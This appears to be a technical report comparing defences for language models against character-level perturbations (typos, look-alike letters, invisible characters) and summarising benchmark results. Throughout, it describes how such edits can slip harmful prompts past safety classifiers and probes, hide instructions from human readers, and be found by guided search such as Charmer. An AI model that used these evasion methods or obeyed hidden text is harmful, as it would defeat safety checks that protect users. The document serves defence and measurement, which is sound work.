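# Defending language models against character-level perturbations: adversarial retraining, input filtering and perplexity detection compared

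## What character perturbations are and how a language model reads them

A character-level perturbation is a change to the characters of a text that leaves its meaning clear to a human reader. Typing errors are the most common example. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and many automated classifiers, process text differently from people, so a change that a reader hardly notices can cause a model to give a wrong answer or allow a forbidden message through a safety check. Engineers can defend a model in three main ways: retrain it on damaged text, clean or block suspicious characters before it receives them, or measure how improbable each text is and block the most improbable ones.

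Take the question "What time does the museum close?" and alter only the word "the".

| Version | On the screen | Characters stored for "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | What time does the museum close? | t, h, e |
| Typo | What time does teh museum close? | t, e, h |
| Look-alike letter | What time does thе museum close? | t, h, Cyrillic е |
| Invisible character | What time does the museum close? | t, h, zero-width space, e |

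A person notices one error in the second line and none in the third and fourth, but the computer stores four different strings. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes how stored text reaches the screen. The encoding maps bits to a code point, which stands for an abstract character, and the font draws a visible shape for that character, called a glyph. Latin "e" (U+0065) and Cyrillic "е" (U+0435) have different code points, but most fonts draw them the same way. The zero-width space also has a code point but is invisible on the screen. Software processes text using the code points.

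### From characters to tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and uses these lists in its computations. A token's number does not record how the token is spelled. Models can learn spellings with enough data, though *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) argues that the missing spelling information makes learning less efficient.

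Most current models build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The procedure splits a large body of text into bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Common words therefore become single tokens and rare ones several, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*. Many vocabularies also include all 256 possible bytes, which lets the tokenizer encode characters that never occurred in its training text. A damaged word therefore causes no error message, because the tokenizer can build it from other tokens in the vocabulary.

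A typo can split a word into unexpected tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token when spelled correctly. Without its "p", it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment"; with a stray "f", it becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "youneg", a typo for "young", which splits into "you" and "neg". The tokens "elf" and "you" are ordinary words whose meanings are unrelated to the original words.

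Invisible characters can break up a word. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one after every letter of a text. The word "the" then becomes six tokens: t, an invisible character, h, another, e, and a third. The model no longer receives its usual token for "the", and half the tokens it does receive are noise. Tokenizers rarely discard such characters by themselves. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that, of ten tokenizers tested, only the t5-small model's ignored any of the invisible characters, and it ignored six.

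The tokens for a misspelt word can differ greatly from those for the correct form. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Benamar and colleagues tested two French language models on 100 misspelt words from each of three collections. They compared the models' tokens for each word, represented as vectors, with those for its correct form. On a scale where 100% means that the two vectors point in the same direction, average similarity was 19% for legal texts, 27% for emails and 39% for medical texts. Larger and newer models cope better with fragmented words, and Zhuo and colleagues found that several lose little accuracy when they receive clean text one letter at a time.

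*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) provides the best evidence that tokenization causes much of the trouble. Across five families of tokenizer, at a noise rate of 10%, changing one character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word disturbed only 1.0 to 1.7. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, whereas changing a character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again. The researchers then trained four models by the same recipe, one of which takes single characters as input, so a changed character cannot alter how a word is split. With a tenth of the characters replaced, that model kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity test, while the other three kept 49% to 55%.

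Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, got a similar result with Laya, a model that chooses among named options. They ranked 16 character edits by how many tokens each added and by how much each reduced the number of correct answers, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement). But token counts don't fully explain an edit's effect. Tao and colleagues found that a word edit shifted a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit that disturbed the tokens by the same amount, presumably because a misspelt word still carries some of its meaning.

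### Four kinds of perturbation

Misspellings use ordinary letters, but a writer or a program has inserted a letter, deleted one, substituted one for another or swapped two neighbours. People make these errors when typing, and so does software that reads scanned pages, which may mistake "rn" for "m". Researchers distinguish natural misspellings, collected from real text, from synthetic ones that a program generates. Hybrid misspellings are real errors that researchers have placed in new sentences.

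Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, have the same or nearly the same shape as the characters they replace but different code points. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognised many look-alikes and restored the intended character, but failed on others that people read easily, including one variant of the digit 7.

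Invisible characters include the zero-width space, joiners and variation selectors. They have legitimate uses. A variation selector normally determines which of two ways the preceding character is displayed. Di Cristofaro gives the example of the emoji "Face with Spiral Eyes", which consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a zero-width joiner and a "dizzy" symbol.

The fourth kind covers changes of case, spacing and accents, which look harmless but can alter the tokens a great deal. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, the word "apple" occupies 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary because capitals and neighbouring spaces produce separate tokens. In an example from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), random changes of case turned a short English sentence from nine tokens into 13, and the two versions shared only the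 tokens for "a", "or", the comma and the question mark. Such changes are part of daily typing in other languages. Turkish speakers on an English keyboard write "s" for "ş", Italians confuse "è" with "é", and Farsi writers may leave out optional marks, all of which Altıntaş and colleagues tested. A single spacing error in the Turkish for "day count" made Llama 3.2's tokenizer produce four fragments that cut across both words.

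Perturbations vary in how clear they leave the meaning. In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) asked five people to identify perturbed words without any surrounding sentence. The participants recovered 72% of words respelled by sound, 63% of those with look-alike characters and 57% of those with typos. Context helps in real text, but a heavily perturbed test set may contain words that people cannot read either, and a model's failures on those words are poor evidence of its weaknesses. *Latent Undertow* (2026) distinguishes between preserving intent and preserving behaviour. An edit preserves intent if a human reader takes both versions to express the same wish, and it preserves behaviour if the model's response stays the same. The definition of a perturbation requires only that the edit preserve intent.

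### Counting the changes

Edit distance usually means Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. To compute it for "the" and "teh", one fills in a grid in which each cell holds the distance between a prefix of "the" and a prefix of "teh".

| | (none) | t | e | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
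| t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row and column count the insertions or deletions needed when one string is empty. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell diagonally up and left, with 1 added if the two letters differ. The bottom-right cell gives the distance, which is 2. Some versions of the measure count a swap of adjacent letters as one edit, which would make the distance 1, so a limit of "two edits" can mean different things in different papers.

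The same calculation also works on tokens, which is how Tao and colleagues used it. Deleting one letter from "development" gives a character distance of 1, but it replaces one token with three, which gives a token distance of 3. Neither distance measures how visible a change is. A look-alike letter and an obvious typo can both have a distance of 1, while "the" with three invisible characters added has a distance of 3 and looks unchanged.

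### Three kinds of harm

The first harm is a wrong answer to a user who isn't attacking the model. A customer mistypes a word, or copies a paragraph containing stray characters from a web page, and the model misinterprets the request.

Character changes can also mislead a safety classifier, which sorts text into harmful and harmless. People have long tried to evade such classifiers. Moffett and Dhingra note that social media users write with similar-looking characters to avoid content moderation. In their tests on older open models, look-alikes were also the more effective way to change decisions about hateful and toxic speech. *Latent Undertow* found that ordinary typos disrupt probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of malicious intent. The danger is greatest when the classifier fails but the main model still understands the text. *Broken-Token* (2025)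 points out that language models can often interpret altered text that the defence in front of them mishandles, so a main model that reads damaged text better can make this harm worse.

The third harm is an instruction hidden from the human reader. Invisible characters can encode a message inside a text that looks normal, and Zhuo and colleagues cite work in which models partly decoded such messages once they had the encoding scheme. The model may read the text correctly, but the person who pasted or approved it could not see the hidden message.

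Accidental noise and deliberate attacks need different tests. Accidental errors are sporadic and don't depend on the model, so averaging a model's performance over many random errors measures their effect well. Zhuo and colleagues describe deliberate perturbations as frequent and structured, and an attacker can also choose which words to alter. Not every deliberate perturbation is hostile. Zhuo and colleagues' own method protects online exams by adding invisible characters to questions, which degrade the answers a chatbot gives to cheating students.

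### Where the three defences act

Adversarial retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model further on perturbed examples paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to ignore the perturbation. The defence adds no step when a user sends a prompt, and it doesn't block any users. However, it requires access to the weights and can reduce accuracy on clean text. The model may also learn to handle little beyond the perturbations in its training set. When Tao and colleagues trained a sentence-comparison model on character noise, it became more robust to character noise but not to missing words.

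An input filter cleans, flags or blocks a prompt before the model receives it, based on countable properties of the prompt's characters. It may delete invisible characters or apply Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of equivalent characters into one standard form. *Broken-Token* proposes counting characters per token. Its 613-character sample passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 when enciphered, so the ratio falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. Light typos change that ratio far less than a cipher does, and a filter that only looks for foreign or invisible characters lets "teh" through because its letters are all ordinary. Filters also damage legitimate text. One that deletes every zero-width joiner splits the spiral-eyed emoji in two, and one that blocks every joiner rejects any message containing that emoji.

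A perplexity detector scores a prompt and flags it if the score exceeds a set threshold, without changing the text or the model. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text's tokens are, on average, to a language model. Perturbed words tend to raise it because they produce unusual token sequences. However, one typo in a long prompt barely changes the average, while harmless program code or text in a rare language may score high. The threshold can also cause errors. Khan and P tested other warning scores, set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, and found that they flagged 8% to 18% on new tasks and languages. The false-alarm rate of a perplexity detector could shift in the same way.

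### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on perturbed inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result, which may be any wrong answer or one particular answer. Khan and P include in the denominator only items that the model answers correctly before perturbation, so that they don't count an existing error as a successful attack.

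Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. After perturbation, it still answers 70 of those correctly, along with two of the ten it originally missed. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 72%. The attack success rate is 22%, because 20 of the 90 correct answers became wrong. Altıntaş and colleagues instead report the relative accuracy drop, which is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Here that is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

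For filters and detectors, the detection rate is the share of perturbed prompts that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. A stricter threshold generally raises both, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

Two further terms describe how hard a test is. A held-out perturbation is a type of perturbation that the designers used only to test the defence. Without one, a good result may show only that the defence recognises its training examples. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. In Khan and P's version, the attacker tries many strings on each item, sees the model's output probabilities and keeps the string that works best.

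## Measuring how much damage they do

In published tests, character-level perturbations lower accuracy by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 90, depending on the model, the task and the kind of change. Anyone choosing a defence should therefore first measure the damage on their own model, using its actual tasks and text from its users.

### Building the test set

The best test set is a sample of tasks from the application's own logs, with personal details removed and a known right answer for each. Public benchmarks can fill gaps, but their questions are usually clean, edited text. A test of a safety classifier needs both harmful and harmless prompts, because a perturbation can make the classifier miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones.

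Perturbations should change only the user's text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) puts typos in the wording of each problem and leaves the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the answer format and any program code intact. A stray letter in code can break the program, which would reveal little about how well the model reads. Numbers should also stay intact, because a typo that turns 15 into 16 changes the right answer.

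The tester then perturbs each task at several strengths, usually measured as the share of words that contain an error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Low rates resemble hurried typing, while high rates show where the model starts to fail, though people may struggle with such text as well. Zhu and colleagues also ran a control that inserted filler such as "um", which lengthens a prompt without damaging any word. If typos lower accuracy and filler doesn't, the extra length can't be the cause.

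Small samples give imprecise estimates of accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is about 8 points for 100 tasks and 2.5 points for 1,000. Testing clean and perturbed versions of the same tasks usually narrows the margin of error on the difference in accuracy. Repeating the test with new random typos shows how much the result depends on where the typos fall.

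The held-out perturbations should be whole kinds, not a few hundred examples of every kind, because a defence built on keyboard typos will probably do well on more keyboard typos. One possible split is:

| | For designing the defence | Held out for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Neighbouring keys, missing letters | Swapped letters, real misspellings from logs |
| Look-alike characters | Cyrillic | Greek |
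| Invisible characters | Zero-width space | Tag characters, a little-used invisible set |
| Case, spacing, accents | Random capitals | Spaces inside words |

If the designers adjust the defence after seeing a held-out result, that kind becomes development data and they need a new one.

For every kind and strength of perturbation, the tester records clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the share of refusals. Refusals are recorded separately because refusing a perturbed question lowers robust accuracy as much as answering it wrongly, although the wrong answer may do more harm. The tester should also count answers in the wrong format separately. Zhuo and colleagues, for instance, gave credit only for a bare whole number inside a box, so a model that solved the problem but wrote "10,000" with a comma scored nothing.

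When a system acts on a model's probabilities, as a classifier with a threshold does, perturbations can do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports tests of six models on perturbed French text. At high perturbation strength, accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points, but the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened for all six models. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities didn't necessarily degrade less.

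### Random noise and a searching attacker

Random perturbations measure the average effect of an edit, but an attacker needs only one edit that works. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a text of L characters, with an alphabet of A characters, has at most (A + 1)(2L + 1) possible single edits. An edit can be made at any of the L characters or the L + 1 gaps, including the two ends, and each place can take any character in the alphabet or none. For 100 characters and an alphabet of 50, the bound is 10,251.

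Suppose one in 200 of these edits changes the model's answer. A test that makes one random edit per text will show a failure rate of 0.5%. An attacker who tries 500 random edits on the same text succeeds with probability 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

Guided search needs fewer tries. Charmer estimates which places in a text affect the model most, tries changes there, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Its developers compared a fast version with DeepWordBug, an older program that picks out the important words but damages them at random. Both programs attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023, while it classified the sentiment of short texts. DeepWordBug succeeded on 51% of the texts with 5.2 edits on average, and Charmer succeeded on 95% with 2.6.

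Charmer was tested on an old model and simple tasks, and its search relied on the model's output probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. But an attacker can also make repeated attempts against newer models and needs only one to succeed, so a low failure rate under random typos is good evidence that a model can handle careless typing, but not that it can withstand attacks.

The same experiments show why the held-out split matters. One defence tested, a robust encoding published by Jones and colleagues in 2020, had done well against attackers who obeyed five restrictions, such as leaving the first letter of each word unchanged. Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of texts when it obeyed all five. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted only the restriction to lowercase English letters, Charmer's success rate rose to 98.09%. A held-out set with capitals, digits and punctuation could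 have revealed the weakness earlier.

### Invisible characters after every letter

Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect of heavy, deliberate perturbation on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after each visible character, choosing them at random from the 256 variation selectors. They did not alter the instructions to the model. In the table, "thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers, and the number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

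| Model | Clean | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The rows start within three points of each other and end almost 70 points apart, so clean accuracy doesn't predict the difference. Within a family, larger models did better under perturbation, but size doesn't explain the gaps between families, since Llama with 70 billion parameters did worse than Qwen with 30 billion. On 100 harder problems from Luogu, a Chinese programming site, three invisible characters lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 40.8 and that of Qwen3-30B with thinking from 53.2 to 0.8.

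The perturbations reduced accuracy more on longer texts. Putting irrelevant background in front of the arithmetic problems made no difference to Qwen3-30B when the text was clean. With one invisible character per visible one, its accuracy in thinking mode fell from 57.5% without the background to 22.3% with the longest version. A test on short questions may therefore understate the damage to a system that reads whole documents.

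Irregular noise also does more damage than regular noise. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when every inserted character was the same variation selector, but 2.2% when the researchers drew from all 256, apparently at three per visible character. Varying the number of insertions had a smaller effect. The thinking mode scored 57.5% with a fixed single insertion and 45.7% with a random number between zero and two, which also averages one. A test set that repeats one invisible character at regular intervals will therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

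To separate the effect of splitting words from that of adding meaningless tokens, the researchers gave the models unaltered problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-30B then scored 91.4%, 2.7 points below its normal 94.1% without thinking, whereas adding one invisible character per visible one had lowered its score by 50.7 points. For this model, the meaningless tokens cause most of the loss in accuracy, so training it to read single letters better would help little. Small models struggled even without the added tokens, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%.

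Visible noise can do more damage than invisible characters. Inserting one letter "A" after each character reduced Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, a larger drop than inserting two caused, because the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with its neighbours into misleading tokens. Telling the model to restore the text before solving the problem recovers part of the loss from invisible characters.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

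Ordinary typing errors are less dramatic but far more common. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages, using a program that imitates a typist at a physical keyboard. The program chooses words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to contain an error as a four-letter word. It places errors more often in the later letters of a word. It inserts and deletes letters, replaces letters with their neighbours on that language's keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It does not change numbers.

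The researchers asked people whether the perturbed sentences looked natural. English speakers accepted 10 of 15 on average, compared with 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard. Arabic was an exception, with averages of 6.0 and 6.6 respectively, so the Arabic results are less reliable.

The number of typos ranged from 10% to 70% of the word count. Scores fell least when the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which Qwen's score barely changed at a typo rate of 10%. They fell most on arithmetic word problems, where the scores of Gemma's instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) dropped from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but didn't narrow the gap between clean and perturbed text.

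The next table gives the share of the clean score that each family lost at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over all tasks.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
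| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Scores fell most in Hindi, Russian and Bengali, though not in every model family, and relatively little in languages that use the Latin script. A service with users in several languages should therefore test each language separately. The negative values mean that Gemma scored slightly higher with typos than without. Typos are unlikely to help a model, so differences of a point or two in this table probably mean little.

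The kind of typos a program generates can matter as much as the number. In four of the languages, the researchers gave a small Gemma model the same arithmetic problems with typos from different generators. At a typo rate of 70%, it solved 38.8% of problems with keyboard-like errors but only 12.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. The researchers suggest that models' training text already contains realistic typos. Tests with random letter errors may therefore overestimate the harm from ordinary typing, although they underestimate what an attacker can achieve. The program that generates keyboard-like errors doesn't model touchscreens or automatic correction, so a service that people use mainly on phones should collect typos from its own logs.

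### Models released in 2026

Zhu and colleagues tested two models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5-9B, along with several older ones. They changed one letter in 10% of the words and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
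| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Neighbouring-key typos degraded the performance of GPT-5.4 without reasoning at least as much as that of the older GPT-4o. The researchers emphasise that reasoning made the loss worse, but they tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 examples per benchmark, and chance could account for part of the difference. Zhuo and colleagues found the opposite with invisible characters, where reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 43.4% to 57.5%. Whether reasoning helps may depend on the kind of perturbation.

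Accuracy again fell most on arithmetic. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with filler words. The researchers attribute most GSM8K failures to damaged numbers. A reader can often guess a misspelt word from context but can rarely recover a number that way. A test that leaves numbers intact, as Zhao and colleagues' does, should find smaller losses.

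The paper's results also show that a single measurement can be unreliable. Three of its experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K problems with neighbouring-key typos in 10% of the words. Accuracy fell by 18 points on 1,000 problems, 5 points on 500 and 38 points on 100. These differences are too large to be due to chance alone, so details of the set-up must also affect the result.

Other recent work also finds that strong models aren't necessarily robust. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 open models recognise what a user wants. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but its drop with typos was nearly nine times the 1.3-point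 drop of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison used one random set of typos on 500 requests, so the exact ratio may not hold.

### Counting perturbations in real traffic

The damage to a service also depends on how often each kind of perturbation occurs, and this can change overnight. Microsoft (2026) counted emails that contained tag characters, which are invisible characters that Unicode originally intended for labelling languages. Its detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. A single phishing campaign with finance-themed sender addresses accounted for about 96% of the volume.

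Weekday counts in the first phase ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, then fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May. On Sundays they fell almost to zero. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that the report contradicts itself by giving both 11 and 26 February as the peak, but the overall trend is clear. A sample from the first week of February, or from any Sunday that spring, would have missed the campaign.

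These figures concern email filters and don't show how often such characters reach chatbots. The sampled messages contained no hidden instructions for a language model. The sender had put tag characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word might miss it. The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own product, where other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

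Attackers vary the invisible characters they use, which is a practical reason to test defenses on held-out kinds of perturbation. Spammers had long used zero-width spaces to evade filters, and Microsoft (2021) had described a steady rise of two other invisible characters in phishing email. A filter that checked only for zero-width spaces would have missed them. Rules that count characters also need testing for false positives. The first version of Microsoft's rule flagged every tag character and kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain them.

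### Using the results

The expected loss from each kind of accidental error is its frequency multiplied by how much it reduces accuracy. Suppose that 20% of prompts contain typos that lower accuracy on those prompts by 4 points, and one in 10,000 contains invisible characters that lower it by 40. The typos then reduce overall accuracy by 0.8 points and the invisible characters by 0.004. A defence that repaired every typo but lowered accuracy on the other 80% of prompts by one point would produce no overall gain.

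The frequency of an edit is a poor guide to the damage it can do in a deliberate attack, because an attacker who finds an edit that works can use it repeatedly. For these attacks, the tester should measure how often an attacker who searches for such edits succeeds and how much harm each success does. If a safety classifier screens prompts before they reach the main model, the tester should count the harmful prompts that the classifier misses and the main model answers. For example, if the classifier misses 30 of 200 perturbed harmful prompts and the main model gives a useful answer to six of those, the rate to reduce is the 3% that get a useful answer rather than the 15% that the classifier misses.

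Some systems need no defence. If a company uses a model only to sort its own staff's notes, nobody gains from fooling it, and realistic typos lower its accuracy by less than the margin of error, then it is sensible to leave the model alone and repeat the measurement when the model or the traffic changes. Otherwise, the choice of defence depends partly on which kind of perturbation causes the loss. An input filter is the first defence to try against invisible characters, while misspellings made of ordinary letters require spelling repair or a model that tolerates them.

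## Cleaning and filtering the input by its characters

An input filter works best against changes recognisable from character codes alone, such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. Simple rules can often restore the original text exactly. But Persian words, formulas and emoji legitimately contain many of the same characters, so a filter also needs rules for when to keep them.

The table below shows the six steps of the procedure applied to one prompt: "How much is teh rent for a 30 m² café?" On the screen, only the typo looks odd. The stored text also has a zero-width space inside "much", a Cyrillic "е" in "rent", and an "é" made of two characters, a plain "e" and a separate accent.

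| Step | Effect on the prompt | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the raw text | None | 40 |
| 2. Normalise | "e" and its separate accent become a single "é" | 39 |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | The zero-width space in "much" disappears | 38 |
| 4. Map look-alikes | The Cyrillic "е" in "rent" becomes a Latin "e" | 38 |
| 5. Compare with the raw text | The filter counts one deletion and one substitution | 38 |
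| 6. Apply rules on countable properties | The filter flags one word with mixed scripts | 38 |

The cleaned prompt still contains "teh", whose letters are all ordinary. It also keeps "m²", which a harsher filter would change to "m2".

### Keeping and normalising the text

The first step is to store the prompt exactly as it arrived, because every later step discards information. Engineers need the original to investigate a false alarm, study an attack or repeat the cleaning after they change a rule.

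Normalisation comes next. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the Unicode Consortium's standard UAX #15, defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalents, such as the two ways of storing "é", should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents represent the same abstract character but may look different, sometimes in ways that matter, as with "5" and a superscript "⁵".

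The standard form NFC replaces only canonical equivalents. To convert text to NFC, a program splits each composite character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines the parts where Unicode has a single character for them. Converting to NFKC takes the same steps, but the program also replaces compatibility equivalents when it splits the text.

| Original | After NFC | After NFKC |
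|---|---|---|
| "e" and a separate accent | é | é |
| Ohm sign | Greek letter Ω | Greek letter Ω |
| "fi" as one joined character | Unchanged | f, i |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 |
| ¼ | Unchanged | 1⁄4 |
| Full-width "Ａ" | Unchanged | A |
| Cyrillic "а" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last two rows show why normalisation isn't enough. Unicode doesn't define a Cyrillic "а" as equivalent to a Latin "a", even though they look alike, so a filter needs a separate step for look-alikes, and another for invisible characters.

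NFC is safe for almost all text. It does not change text in Latin-1, a character set that covers most Western European languages. Neither NFC nor NFKC changes program code in ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters. But the Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares NFKC to converting capitals to lower case, which helps a program match words but can remove distinctions that matter.

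One solution is to keep one copy of the text for reading and make another for matching. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* for 983,004 digitised volumes from Harvard Library. In the reading copy, they only applied NFC and removed zero-width spaces, leaving line breaks, curly quotes, joined letters and accents unchanged. To find duplicate passages, they made a temporary copy with NFKC and simplified punctuation, then discarded it. The unmodified text remains available in an earlier release. A prompt filter can likewise give the model the NFC text and use an NFKC copy only to search for matches, such as a forbidden word written in full-width letters.

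Joining two normalised texts can produce one that isn't normalised. If the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex, the result has two characters where NFC requires a single "â". A service that inserts a prompt into a template or adds a retrieved document should therefore clean the assembled text again.

### Removing invisible characters

Unicode gives most invisible characters the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so a filter can look up the whole set instead of relying on a handwritten list. The set includes the zero-width space, the joiners, all 256 variation selectors and the tag characters. A list based on past attacks isn't enough, as the phishing emails that Microsoft tracked show.

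The filter deletes each invisible character unless a writing system or an emoji needs it in that position. Deleting one can bring together a letter and an accent that it had separated, so the filter should then apply NFC again.

Some invisible characters control the direction of text and can make a line appear on screen in a different order from the one in which the model reads it. The Unicode Consortium's rules for display names in email addresses forbid most of these controls but allow three simple direction marks, which can occur in ordinary Arabic and Hebrew text. The same exception makes sense for prompts.

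### Mapping look-alike characters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), or UTS #39, provides a long list of look-alike characters and a method for testing whether two strings look the same. The method turns each string into a "skeleton" by splitting composite characters, removing ignorable characters, replacing every remaining character with a standard representative of its shape, and splitting the result again. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, as do "Paypal" in Latin letters and a copy with a Cyrillic "а".

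Skeletons are useful only for comparison. The digit 1 turns into a lowercase "l", so "11 tickets" in a prompt would become "ll tickets". The method also equates the Turkish dotless "ı" with "i", although the two letters distinguish words such as "kır" (countryside) and "kir" (dirt). The Consortium states that nobody should use the mappings to normalise identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, and they are even less suitable for rewriting whole sentences.

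A filter that rewrites text needs a smaller table. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compiled one that replaces 26 Cyrillic characters, 19 Greek ones and two others with the Latin letters they resemble. But even this table does harm if the filter applies it to every word. The Russian word for sugar, "сахар", would become the meaningless "caxap", because all its letters are in the table. A safer filter replaces look-alikes only in words that mix scripts, such as "rent" in the example.

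NFC may have merged a Cyrillic letter and its accent into one character, which a table of plain letters doesn't contain. The skeleton method avoids this by splitting composite characters first, and a rewriting filter can do the same and recombine them afterwards.

To find words that mix scripts, a program lists the scripts each character belongs to and flags the word if no script appears in every list. Digits and most punctuation count as part of all scripts. Japanese normally combines three scripts, so UTS #39 treats them as a single writing system. The standard uses several versions of the word "Circle" to show what the test can detect.

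| Version of "Circle" | Does the test detect it? | What else could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic letters among Latin ones | Yes | |
| Entirely Cyrillic look-alikes | No | Comparison with the surrounding words |
| Mathematical letters, which belong to all scripts | No | NFKC |
| The digit 1 in place of "l" | No | Spelling repair |

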